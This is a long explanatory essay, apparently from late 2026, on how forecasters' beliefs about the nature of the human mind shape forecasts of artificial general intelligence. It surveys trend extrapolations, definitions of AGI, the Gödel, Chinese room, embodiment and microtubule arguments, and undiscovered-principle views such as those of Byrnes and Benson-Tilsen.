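# Missing ingredient or wrong architecture: how beliefs about the mind shape forecasts of human-level AI

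## What is a prior about the mind, and why does a forecast of AI need one?

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence are estimates of when machines will match people at intellectual work. AI companies, academic researchers and amateur forecasters all make them, and their dates differ by decades. They disagree partly because they interpret recent progress differently, and partly because they hold different beliefs about what human thinking consists of, which have little to do with current machines. Someone who thinks the brain is a computer whose parts engineers can copy will interpret an impressive AI result differently from someone who suspects that thought depends on something no one has found yet.

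Forecasts of human-level AI are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is called a *timeline*. A timeline is best given as probabilities over years, because "AGI in 2035" could mean that the forecaster is nearly certain of that date or gives it only even odds. If a forecaster puts 20% on AGI by 2030 and 50% on AGI by 2040, then 2040 is her median, the figure that tends to appear in headlines.

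A *prior* is what a forecaster believes, and how strongly, before weighing a given piece of evidence. Suppose two people hear that an AI system has proved a hard theorem. Both think this news is three times as likely if present methods lead to AGI as it is if those methods lack something essential. One had put an 80% probability on something essential being missing. The news lowers her odds from 4:1 to 4:3, or about 57%. The other had put the probability at 20% and ends at about 8%. Neither has made a mistake, and they agree on how strong the evidence is, but they still expect different futures because their priors differed. Something like this happens among professionals. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations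 and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

Most of the evidence now in dispute concerns large language models (LLMs). Developers build an LLM by feeding text to a neural network, a web of simple units with adjustable connections, and nudging the connections until the network predicts the next word well. They usually train it further on feedback and on set tasks. Then they freeze the connections, so nothing a user later tells the model changes them. All this takes a lot of arithmetic, which researchers call *compute*. They count it in FLOP, single operations such as one multiplication, and rate machines in FLOP/s, operations per second. More compute has tended to produce better models in a fairly regular way, so people are tempted to extrapolate the trend.

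### A trend line needs a finish line

The best-known trend line comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time (METR also gives a figure for 80%). Horizons have grown exponentially, but to get a date from that growth, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is long enough to count as human-level AI. There are arguments for a day, a month and ten years.

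The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran into this problem when it tried to date the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than code without it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon he required from three years to one. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that was one reason his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and this part of the shift required no new measurements of time horizons.

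By August the group preferred another measure, *coding uplift*: the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady pace. If uplift today is *u*, the doubling time is *d* months and the finish line is *U*, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

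Kokotajlo's median guesses in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a finish line at an uplift of 20. Reaching it takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. On the same trend, the wait would be 10 months if the finish line were 5 and 38 months if it were 200.

Because growth is exponential, a fortyfold disagreement about how much uplift AGI requires moves the forecast by only a little over two years. But someone who thinks human researchers contribute something that faster coding never turns into can accept every number above and still deny that any amount of uplift brings AGI. More data on uplift will not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether uplift is the right measure. A forecast needs a view of the mind to answer that question. This is also why people who disagree about the mind differ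 by decades, far more than the months or few years that separate people who disagree about doubling times.

Even the current height of the trend line depends on which tasks are plotted. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. It puts the horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies at two or three times shorter than on METR's, and adds that this gap does not seem to be growing fast. The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that real work is far messier than benchmark work and that the gap between the two widens every month. How much weight a forecaster gives each kind of task depends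 on what they think human intelligence is for, and one who thinks it is mostly for coping with mess will weight Naam's data heavily.

### Three views, and four questions that sort them better

According to the *missing-ingredient view*, human cognition contains something undiscovered that machines lack. According to the *wrong-architecture view*, the brain is a biological computer, and current AI systems lack identifiable parts of the brain's design or way of learning. According to the *scaling view*, current methods will reach AGI with more computation, data and engineering.

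These labels overlap a lot. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, seems to fit the wrong-architecture label. He wants machines with a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of one's own actions. His design predicts an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel or word. But *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer that lays out his programme, attributes to sceptics of scaling in general the belief that evolution gave human minds some "fundamental primitive of intelligence", which is a missing-ingredient view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in the article that AI has left an age of scaling and returned to an age of research, which suggests that there is something to find but doesn't specify what. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher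 who studies the brain's algorithms, also fits both labels.

The wrong-architecture and scaling views also overlap, since the large companies are working on some of the proposed parts themselves. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build very large models that simulate the world. If such a model, combined with an LLM, one day does everything a person can, both LeCun's side and the scaling side will say they were right.

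Four questions do the sorting better than the labels do:

1. Can a computer have the missing thing?
2. Can anyone yet specify it?
3. Is it one thing or many?
4. Is present work already acquiring it?

They also split the missing-ingredient view into two positions that imply very different dates. The strong form holds that the mind depends on a *non-computational ingredient*, which no computer program could have, while the moderate form holds that what's missing is an *undiscovered principle*, an algorithm or idea that a computer could use once someone finds it.

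| Position | Can a computer have it? | Can anyone specify it? | One or many? | Is present work acquiring it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-computational ingredient | No | Rarely | Usually one | No |
| Undiscovered principle | Yes | Not yet | Usually one | Not knowingly |
| Wrong architecture | Yes | Yes, at least in outline | Usually several | In part |
| Scaling | Yes | No need to | Either | Yes |

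Anyone who believes that no program could have the missing ingredient will forecast that software never reaches AGI. For everyone else, the forecast depends heavily on whether the ingredient has a specification. Engineers can fund and schedule work on a part they can describe, but if the ingredient still has to be discovered, forecasters have to estimate the date from how often discoveries of that size occur.

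People differ in how precisely they specify what AI lacks. LeCun has something like a blueprint. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. This describes how the system would perform but not how it would work. Ben Goertzel, who was building towards AGI when most of the field thought the idea crazy, said in the same article that Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, lacks a creative spark. Goertzel fully expects machines to surpass people, but it is hard to tell from this remark what an engineer should build.

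The number of missing ingredients affects how a forecast spreads probability over dates, as well as its median. If only one idea is missing, AGI could follow soon after a paper that supplies it, with little warning in charts of past progress. With ten missing, AGI has to wait for the slowest, but observers can watch the others arrive.

People who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether current work is already acquiring what is missing. LLMs work by predicting the next piece of text, but Transformer points out that current models have had to build complex representations of language to do this as well as they do. Someone could therefore accept LeCun's whole list of what a mind needs and still expect AGI early, because they think enough training will produce those parts without anyone designing them.

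### What the definition of AGI does to the date

A view of the mind also affects a forecast when the forecaster decides what to call AGI. A Florida teenager, for example, must log 50 supervised hours of driving to get a licence, and the Transformer article describes its writer learning enough in about that time to pass the test. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, hundreds of human lifetimes of practice. Waymo has built a driver if the word means something that drives, but has not come close if it means something that learns to drive the way a teenager does. The two definitions differ over *sample efficiency*, how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill.

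Definitions of AGI differ in the same way. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is a test of output. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score machines on ten domains from a psychological theory of human cognition. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% on this measure, with critical deficits in areas including long-term memory. A model could therefore do more and more paid work while its memory score stayed low.

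Suppose an LLM does every office job well but has no *continual learning*, meaning lasting learning from experience during use. It is AGI if the term means doing the work people do, but if the term means learning as people learn, AGI could still be twenty years off. One can argue that such an LLM is impossible because a job consists largely of learning. A new employee becomes useful after six months because of what she has picked up, so a machine that cannot learn on the job cannot do the job. The reply is that a machine might get the same result by using written notes, very long inputs and frequent retraining in place of memory. Forecasters who accept this reply need a separate date for each definition of AGI, while those who accept the original argument can use one date for both.

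People already reach opposite conclusions about the same machines for this reason. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says in Musser's article that AGI arrived with the first LLMs. They were barely articulate, but they could do things no one had directly trained them to do, and he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Bach and Goertzel, looking at much stronger models, say AGI has not yet arrived.

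The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about timelines to definitions, in a review that language models largely drafted and the researchers then checked. A forecaster can also protect almost any prior by changing the definition after the fact. According to Musser, researchers used to redraw the boundary after each advance to keep machines on the other side, and the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

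### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with a range of March 2028 to October 2036 for the latter. In 2020 the platform's median for AGI was about 2070. The criteria for a general AI system include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to unmask the machine (*When will the first general AI system be devised*, Manifold's copy of the question), and Sarma and colleagues consider the bar lower than in many definitions. The AI Futures Project uses a higher bar and still expects an earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, if no one deliberately slows development, an AI researcher able to replace a company's whole human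 research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Under the same condition, they gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the AI researcher a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. Sarma and colleagues report that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected sizable effects on society by 2040, and that the median expert predicted AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century".

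## Could the mind contain something no computer program can have?

If the strong form of the missing-ingredient view is right, no trend in time horizons or coding uplift leads to AGI, however steep. But several of the best-known arguments for this view are about understanding or consciousness, and a machine might do the work without either.

### The argument from copying the brain

The most general case against the strong form comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. An *emulation* of a brain would be a program that reproduces the workings of the brain's parts closely enough to behave as the brain does. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), argues as follows:

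1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

He uses "AI" to mean human-level intelligence, and "before long" could mean centuries from now. Something like a nuclear war might prevent it.

Suppose a program could calculate which signals each neuron sends, given the signals it receives. Enough of these simulated neurons, connected in the right pattern, would send the muscles the same signals as the original brain, and so produce the same speech and writing. Nobody would have to understand thought for this to work. If the brain contains an undiscovered ingredient, the copy would have it too, unless no computation can reproduce the ingredient's effects.

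The argument is a weak guide to when AGI will arrive, since it is compatible with AGI in 2300. It also has no bearing on LLMs, because nobody made them by copying a brain. But anyone who expects software never to reach AGI has to reject one of the argument's premises. *Emulation argument for human-level AI*, a short reference entry, suggests that the most debated point is whether an emulation could be conscious, or whether intelligence requires consciousness.

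### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician's mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejects the premise that the brain is a machine, at least if the brain's workings are supposed to explain the mind. His evidence is a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about *formal systems*, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

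For any consistent system S that can do basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S could prove G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore cannot prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, took this to refute the idea that minds are machines. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, divides his reasoning into four steps:

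1. Every machine with a finite number of states and instructions corresponds to a formal system, because someone with enough paper could write out its operations as the steps of a proof.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic, and these are the theorems of its system.
3. If the system is consistent, the machine cannot produce its own Gödel sentence, G, as true.
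4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so the person can do something that the machine cannot.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom doesn't defeat the argument, because it makes a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a rule for adding Gödel sentences forever has one that the rule never adds. Lucas compares the argument to a game in which his opponent names any machine and Lucas then points out something it can't do. As Krajewski notes, neural networks and machine learning don't change which functions computers can compute, so if the argument worked, it would also apply to LLMs and whatever replaces them.

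The trouble is in the last step, because Gödel's reasoning establishes only a conditional: *if* S is consistent, then G is true. To assert G itself, a person must also know that S is consistent. S can prove the conditional too. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, explains that formalising this proof inside the system is the main work in Gödel's second theorem, according to which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If it could, it could use the conditional to derive G, which is impossible.

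So the mathematician and the machine can both establish "if S is consistent, then G", and the mathematician can go further only if she can tell whether S is consistent, which she often can't. Krajewski's example is NF, a set theory devised by the philosopher W. V. Quine. At the time he wrote, logicians did not know whether NF was consistent, even though they could study it from outside the system. If someone unknowingly applies Lucas's method to an inconsistent system, the Gödel sentence he declares true is false, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that sentence. Krajewski proves in general that anyone who systematically applies the method falls into inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* traces the standard objection to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960 and reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's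 fail.

Lucas anticipated part of this and replied that people make mistakes but are not inconsistent in the way a formal system is. An inconsistent system proves every statement, while people who notice a contradiction in their beliefs give up at least one of them. He also thought that we must assume we are consistent to think at all. But we can need an assumption without knowing that it is true, and Lucas himself pointed out that common-sense set theory contained a contradiction that people had not noticed.

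People may also have blind spots of the same kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes a sentence that the philosopher C. H. Whiteley put to Lucas, and that everyone else can consistently assert: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas. He held that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no one can ever solve. He believed the first, but knew his theorems did not prove it. In a 1972 remark quoted by Krajewski, he allowed that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might discover it by experience, although they could never prove the equivalence. This possibility seems less strange now that companies produce AI systems by training them, without proving what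 they will output.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and offered a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers reviewed the book in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). He found the new version more interesting than the old one and noted that most readers had ignored it. Penrose starts by supposing that some formal system F captures all his reasoning. He knows that his reasoning is *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Supposing that he is F, he can conclude that F is sound, and that F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound too. He can then conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove this sentence, even though it is supposed to capture everything he can work out once he assumes that he is F. From this contradiction, he concludes that no formal system captures his reasoning.

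Here Penrose needs to know only that he himself is sound. He doesn't need to inspect a machine and certify it as consistent. Chalmers thinks the argument is most vulnerable in assuming this self-knowledge, and he tries to show that the claim to know one's own soundness produces a contradiction by itself. If Chalmers is right, the contradiction that Penrose derives is no evidence against F.

The historical record also gives Penrose little support. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 and that no one found the error until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that only what they regard as "unassailably" true has to be sound. McDermott thought this much too vague.

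Even if Lucas were right, AGI might not come any later. He expected machines to outdo people in many respects and described what they could not answer as "a rather niggling, even trivial, question", and no job consists of asserting one's own Gödel sentence. He also conceded that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might start to have a mind of its own. He would not have called it a machine, but its makers could still have used it to do work.

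Penrose's position has larger consequences for forecasts. He accepts that the brain is a physical object but denies that a computer can emulate it, because he thinks human understanding depends on physics that is not computable. He says we need a much deeper grasp of space, time and the laws that govern them before we can understand consciousness. If intellectual work depends on the same physics, AGI would require a revolution in physics and then a device that exploits it. Someone who gives this a 5% chance should cap the probability that software ever reaches AGI at 95%. If she would otherwise have given AGI a 50% chance by 2040, her figure falls to 47.5%, so a small credence in Penrose's view hardly changes a forecast.

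### Understanding and consciousness

The philosopher John Searle accepts that the brain is a machine and that a computer could simulate it, but he denies that the simulation would have a mind. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he argues that running a program is never enough to produce *intentionality*, the property thoughts have of being about something, such as Paris.

To show this, Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and can't even tell Chinese writing from meaningless squiggles. He has batches of Chinese symbols and rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back strings of symbols. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program would also have only symbols and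 rules, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand either.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (the manipulation of symbols by their form) doesn't suffice for semantics (what the symbols mean). Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as thinking machines, but he believes an artificial one would need causal powers equal to a brain's. These are the capacity to produce a mind, rather than a description of how a brain behaves. He doesn't specify which features of brain tissue provide this capacity, so the ingredient he thinks programs lack is hard to look for.

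The usual answer to Searle is that the man does the job of a processor, and if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system, including the rules and the stored symbols. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics reply that a second mind might then be running in his head without his knowing it. That would be odd, but the example already assumes something odd, that a person could memorise a rulebook that can answer any question in Chinese.

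Forecasters don't have to settle whether the program understands, because Searle's thought experiment assumes that it answers every question correctly. If AGI means matching people at intellectual work, Searle grants AGI and denies only that it understands what it is doing. Someone who uses the Chinese room to defend a late date for AGI must also assume that a machine without understanding will eventually make mistakes that reveal the lack, though the man in the room makes none.

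The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related case about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) disputes the assumption that the right computation is enough for a system to be conscious, that is, to have experiences. He defends *biological naturalism*, the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Seth concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

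Johannes Kleiner, a researcher in mathematical approaches to consciousness, argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to give those properties to a machine that isn't alive.

Another dispute is whether simulating a brain would produce consciousness. Someone who agrees with Seth can say it wouldn't, just as a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet. In a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor answers that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies. Consciousness could be like the hurricane or like the calculator, and it isn't obvious how to find out which. Intellectual work looks much more like the calculator, since a correct proof written by a simulated mathematician is still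 a correct proof.

Seth separates intelligence from consciousness. Like Searle, he can accept Chalmers's third premise if "AI" means something that behaves intelligently, and reject it if "AI" means something with a mind. Biological naturalism would delay AGI only if some intellectual work required consciousness, and anyone who claims this should be able to name that work. Every task that a presumably unconscious machine completes can be ruled out as an example.

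### Dreyfus on bodies and situations

Searle grants that the program succeeds, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that programs would. He was already well known for his doubts about chess programs when, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption behind the AI of his day that intelligence consists of following rules for manipulating facts about the world.

Suppose a programmer writes a rule telling a household robot to offer guests a chair. The rule shouldn't apply to a guest in a wheelchair, or one who has come to carry the chairs away. So the programmer adds exceptions, but recognising when each one applies takes more rules, which have exceptions too. People don't get caught in this regress. According to Dreyfus, this is because they have bodies, needs and habits, and are already in the middle of doing something, so the relevant features of a situation stand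 out to them without their having to sort through a neutral list of facts. A host sees that someone needs a seat, and a skilled driver changes gear without consulting the rule she may have learned as a beginner.

Dreyfus's argument is strong against writing down common sense as a list of rules, but it is much less clear that it applies to systems that learn. A neural network runs on exact rules, but they are rules for adjusting and multiplying numbers, not rules about chairs or guests. The network learns whatever it can do with chairs from examples, which is closer to Dreyfus's picture of skill than to the programs he attacked. His argument depends on how a program gets its abilities, whereas Lucas's, if it worked, would apply to any program.

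Dreyfus later accepted that neural networks avoid the regress of rules, but he questioned whether they could generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many different patterns, and a network has to pick the one a person would pick. He thought it would do so reliably only if it had something like a human body and human needs, since these determine what people regard as similar. An LLM has no body, but it trains on an enormous amount of text by people who have one, and their sense of what matters affects what they write. It is an empirical question whether the text preserves enough of that sense for an LLM to generalise as people do.

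A follower of Dreyfus could reply to Chalmers that an emulated brain without a body or surroundings wouldn't be intelligent, so the third premise is false as it stands. But engineers could connect the emulation to a robot, or to a simulated body in a simulated world. The missing part would then be something people can name and build, which puts Dreyfus's later objection closer to the wrong-architecture view. How much the need for a body would delay AGI depends on how much intellectual work relies on knowledge that people get only by having one, and his argument doesn't yield an estimate of that.

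### Computers inside neurons

In the 1980s the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff and his colleagues developed a theory in which *microtubules* process information. Microtubules are tiny protein tubes that help to organise the inside of a cell, and their building blocks, molecules called tubulins, can switch between shapes. In this theory the brain is a computer with far more working parts than most people think.

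In an interview, Digital Podcast's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he contrasts this with what he takes to be the usual approach in AI, which treats a neuron as roughly one bit that is either firing or not. He gives each neuron about 10⁸ tubulins, each switching about 10⁷ times a second, or 10¹⁵ operations a second per neuron. With about 10¹¹ neurons, the whole brain performs

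10⁸ × 10⁷ × 10¹¹ = 10²⁶ operations per second.

His figures vary a little. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on that year's Singularity Summit, gives his figure as 10²⁵. The conventional estimate, which counts switching at the connections between neurons, is about 10¹⁸ at most, according to *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe*, an essay on a website of Ray Kurzweil's writings.

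Here the supposed ingredient increases the compute AGI would need but doesn't make AGI impossible. Hameroff can accept all of Chalmers's premises except "before long". The gap between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁶ is a factor of a hundred million, or about 27 doublings. Closing it would take about 27 years if the compute a developer can afford doubled every year, or about 53 years if it doubled every two years.

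This delay applies only if a machine has to reproduce what the tubulins do, and there is a good reason to doubt that. A program can emulate a pocket calculator without simulating the electrons in its chip, because only the state of each switch matters to the answer. Likewise, if tubulins affect thought only by influencing when a neuron fires, a simple rule for the neuron's firing might replace all 10¹⁵ operations. It is also not obvious that a protein changing shape is equivalent to a multiplication. To defend the larger figure, Hameroff would have to show that the details inside the neuron affect thinking in ways that no such shortcut can capture.

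According to Singularity Weblog, he later came to believe that no amount of computation, even in the microtubules, could explain conscious experience on its own. He and Penrose set out their theory, known as Orch OR, in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*. In quantum physics, a system can be in a combination of several states at once, called a *superposition*. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that tubulins enter superpositions together, and that these collapse through a new physical process that is essential for consciousness.

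Stanley Klein, one of the scientists who replied to Penrose in the 1990s, doubted that such quantum effects could survive in the brain, which he argued is too warm and has floppy proteins that can vibrate in an enormous number of ways. Penrose had also conceded that neurons fire according to classical physics. He had suggested that microtubules alter the strength of the connections between neurons, but did not say what quantum effects could do there that ordinary chemistry could not. Hameroff and colleagues (2002) responded to such doubts with a model of pathways through tubulin in which quantum effects might resist disturbance from their surroundings, but a model shows at most that this is possible. Better physics would not answer Chalmers's objection that it is no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

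Quantum effects wouldn't by themselves make the brain impossible for a program to simulate, since an ordinary computer can simulate standard quantum mechanics, although often very slowly. Penrose also needs the collapse to be non-computable, and his main reason for believing it is non-computable is the argument from Gödel's theorem. Even if he is right, engineers might build a device that uses the same physics. In 1987, before he began working with Penrose, Hameroff ended a book by imagining large arrays of microtubules into which people could download their minds. If Orch OR were true and intelligence depended on it, AGI would require hardware of roughly that kind, and no increase in ordinary compute would bring it closer.

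## Could there be a principle of intelligence that no one has found?

According to the moderate form of the missing-ingredient view, AGI depends on an undiscovered principle that an ordinary computer could run, so it needs no exotic physics. On this view, more compute won't supply the principle, though it may make the experiments cheaper. People who hold the view give very different dates. Steven Byrnes expects AGI probably in 5 to 25 years, while Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes about AI risk, has put his median at about 2075.

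### One core idea

Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who trained as a physicist, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs don't have it. He won't call a system AGI until it can do things like write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. Groups of people can do this without a more intelligent species directing them. He expects that LLMs will never be able to, whatever extra training and tools developers give them. He thinks developers are making up for the missing core with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

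Byrnes's evidence that the core exists is the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. He describes it as about a hundred million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and thinks the whole sheet runs more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers do. Byrnes judges these theories by a demanding standard: anyone with a correct and complete one could write a program that would see, talk, run companies and invent new sciences. The simulations people have built so far fall far short of that.

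Byrnes thinks the core differs from LLMs mainly in how it learns. An LLM gets most of its power from imitating its training text, and he thinks people learn differently. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand usually asks what it means instead of starting to repeat it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their sign language. Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained on text without grammar would ever develop grammar.

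He compares the core to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman after that takes little. So he expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and *superintelligence*, an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In calendar time, he expects the new kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in 0 to 2 years.

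Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run such an AGI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using on LLMs in 2022. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten of the H100 chips common in data centres, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would do that much computation in 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or 23 days. This is close to the couple of weeks he expects a training run to last once researchers use several good chips.

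Outsiders can't check much of this. Byrnes says he bases the compute figure on many opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't argue for his claim that LLMs will fall short. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he explains that he keeps his ideas about what powerful AI requires to himself because, if they are right, they could help someone build it sooner. That policy is consistent with his fear of AGI, but it leaves the biological argument as the main part that others can examine.

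In June 2026 he added a note to the 2023 post that makes the claim about LLMs harder to test. He regrets having written that they would "plateau". Chess engines get much stronger every couple of years, but they aren't about to take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. Rising benchmark scores don't contradict this view, so testing it requires a task that LLMs are expected to stay bad at, such as founding that company.

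### Several ideas, in sequence

Benson-Tilsen thinks more than one idea is missing. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he describes a "conceptual AGI" view, that people will first make AGI by combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence. His examples of existing ideas include search, probability distributions, universal computation and gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. On this view, ideas of this size depend on a few exceptional thinkers, and work on many of them can't begin until someone has finished an earlier one. The view could be true even if we already have all the ideas we need. Benson-Tilsen thinks we don't, though he doesn't hold this very strongly, and he says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

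He restated the case in 2025 in a written exchange with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He argued that intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, which a computer doesn't contain by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge. Because we have no strong evidence that researchers have found most of these ideas, he thought we should be fairly uncertain about when AGI will arrive and spread our probability over many decades.

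Most people who disagree will cite LLMs as the strong evidence. Benson-Tilsen replies that we infer too much from their performance. If someone talks fluently about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, we infer that she could recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting, or alter one and see what follows. This inference usually works for people, but he thinks it fails for LLMs because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. When an LLM does something that seemed to need general intelligence, we should conclude partly that the LLM is more general than we expected, and partly that the task needed less intelligence than we thought. He says people draw the first conclusion and forget the second.

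Taken too far, this would let him explain away any success, and Demski complains that it resembles arguing for a god of the gaps. But Benson-Tilsen also made predictions that could turn out to be wrong. He wrote that in the next few years, LLMs probably wouldn't, on their own, do insightful science or come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. They also probably wouldn't match the LLMs of the day after training on 300 times less data.

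Benson-Tilsen often hears that AGI needs just one more thing, such as memory, continual learning, AIs that do AI research, or self-play. He replies that a paper demonstrating some version of X rarely provides the full power that people meant by "X". For example, self-play gave AlphaZero an endless supply of opponents at its own level, but it only played fixed games against copies of itself. The play of children, and the contests between animals that drove evolution, have far more structure, and nobody knows how to reproduce it.

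Benson-Tilsen gives a similar answer to people who see no obstacle to AGI, saying that a bridge doesn't stay up just because nobody can see a reason for it to fall. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objected that some things do succeed unless something stops them, as when farmers bred better cattle for centuries without understanding heredity. Benson-Tilsen replied that the farmers started with cattle, which already worked, and he grants that AGI would come substantially sooner if engineers were tinkering with emulated brains. The strength of this reply depends on whether a trained LLM is more like a cow or an unassembled heap of parts. Companies now improve working models from one generation to the next, so AI development looks more like breeding than it did when he wrote.

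Benson-Tilsen also disputes the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that the chance of reaching AGI in any given year was unusually high. Shulman said that spending on compute was growing about four times as fast as it had for most of AI's history, so researchers were running quickly through the amounts that AGI might need. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning only if every necessary input is growing. The number of people thinking in an original way about intelligence is growing much more slowly than spending on compute, and many newcomers to the field scale up or vary existing ideas.

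### What the size of the genome limits

If the brain's algorithm were enormously complicated, both Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen would probably be too optimistic. Byrnes replies that it has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and since each position holds one of four letters, it takes 2 bits to record. The whole genome therefore holds at most

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits,

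or about 775 megabytes. Geneticists who look for the parts that natural selection has preserved usually find around a tenth of the total, and those parts have to build the liver as well.

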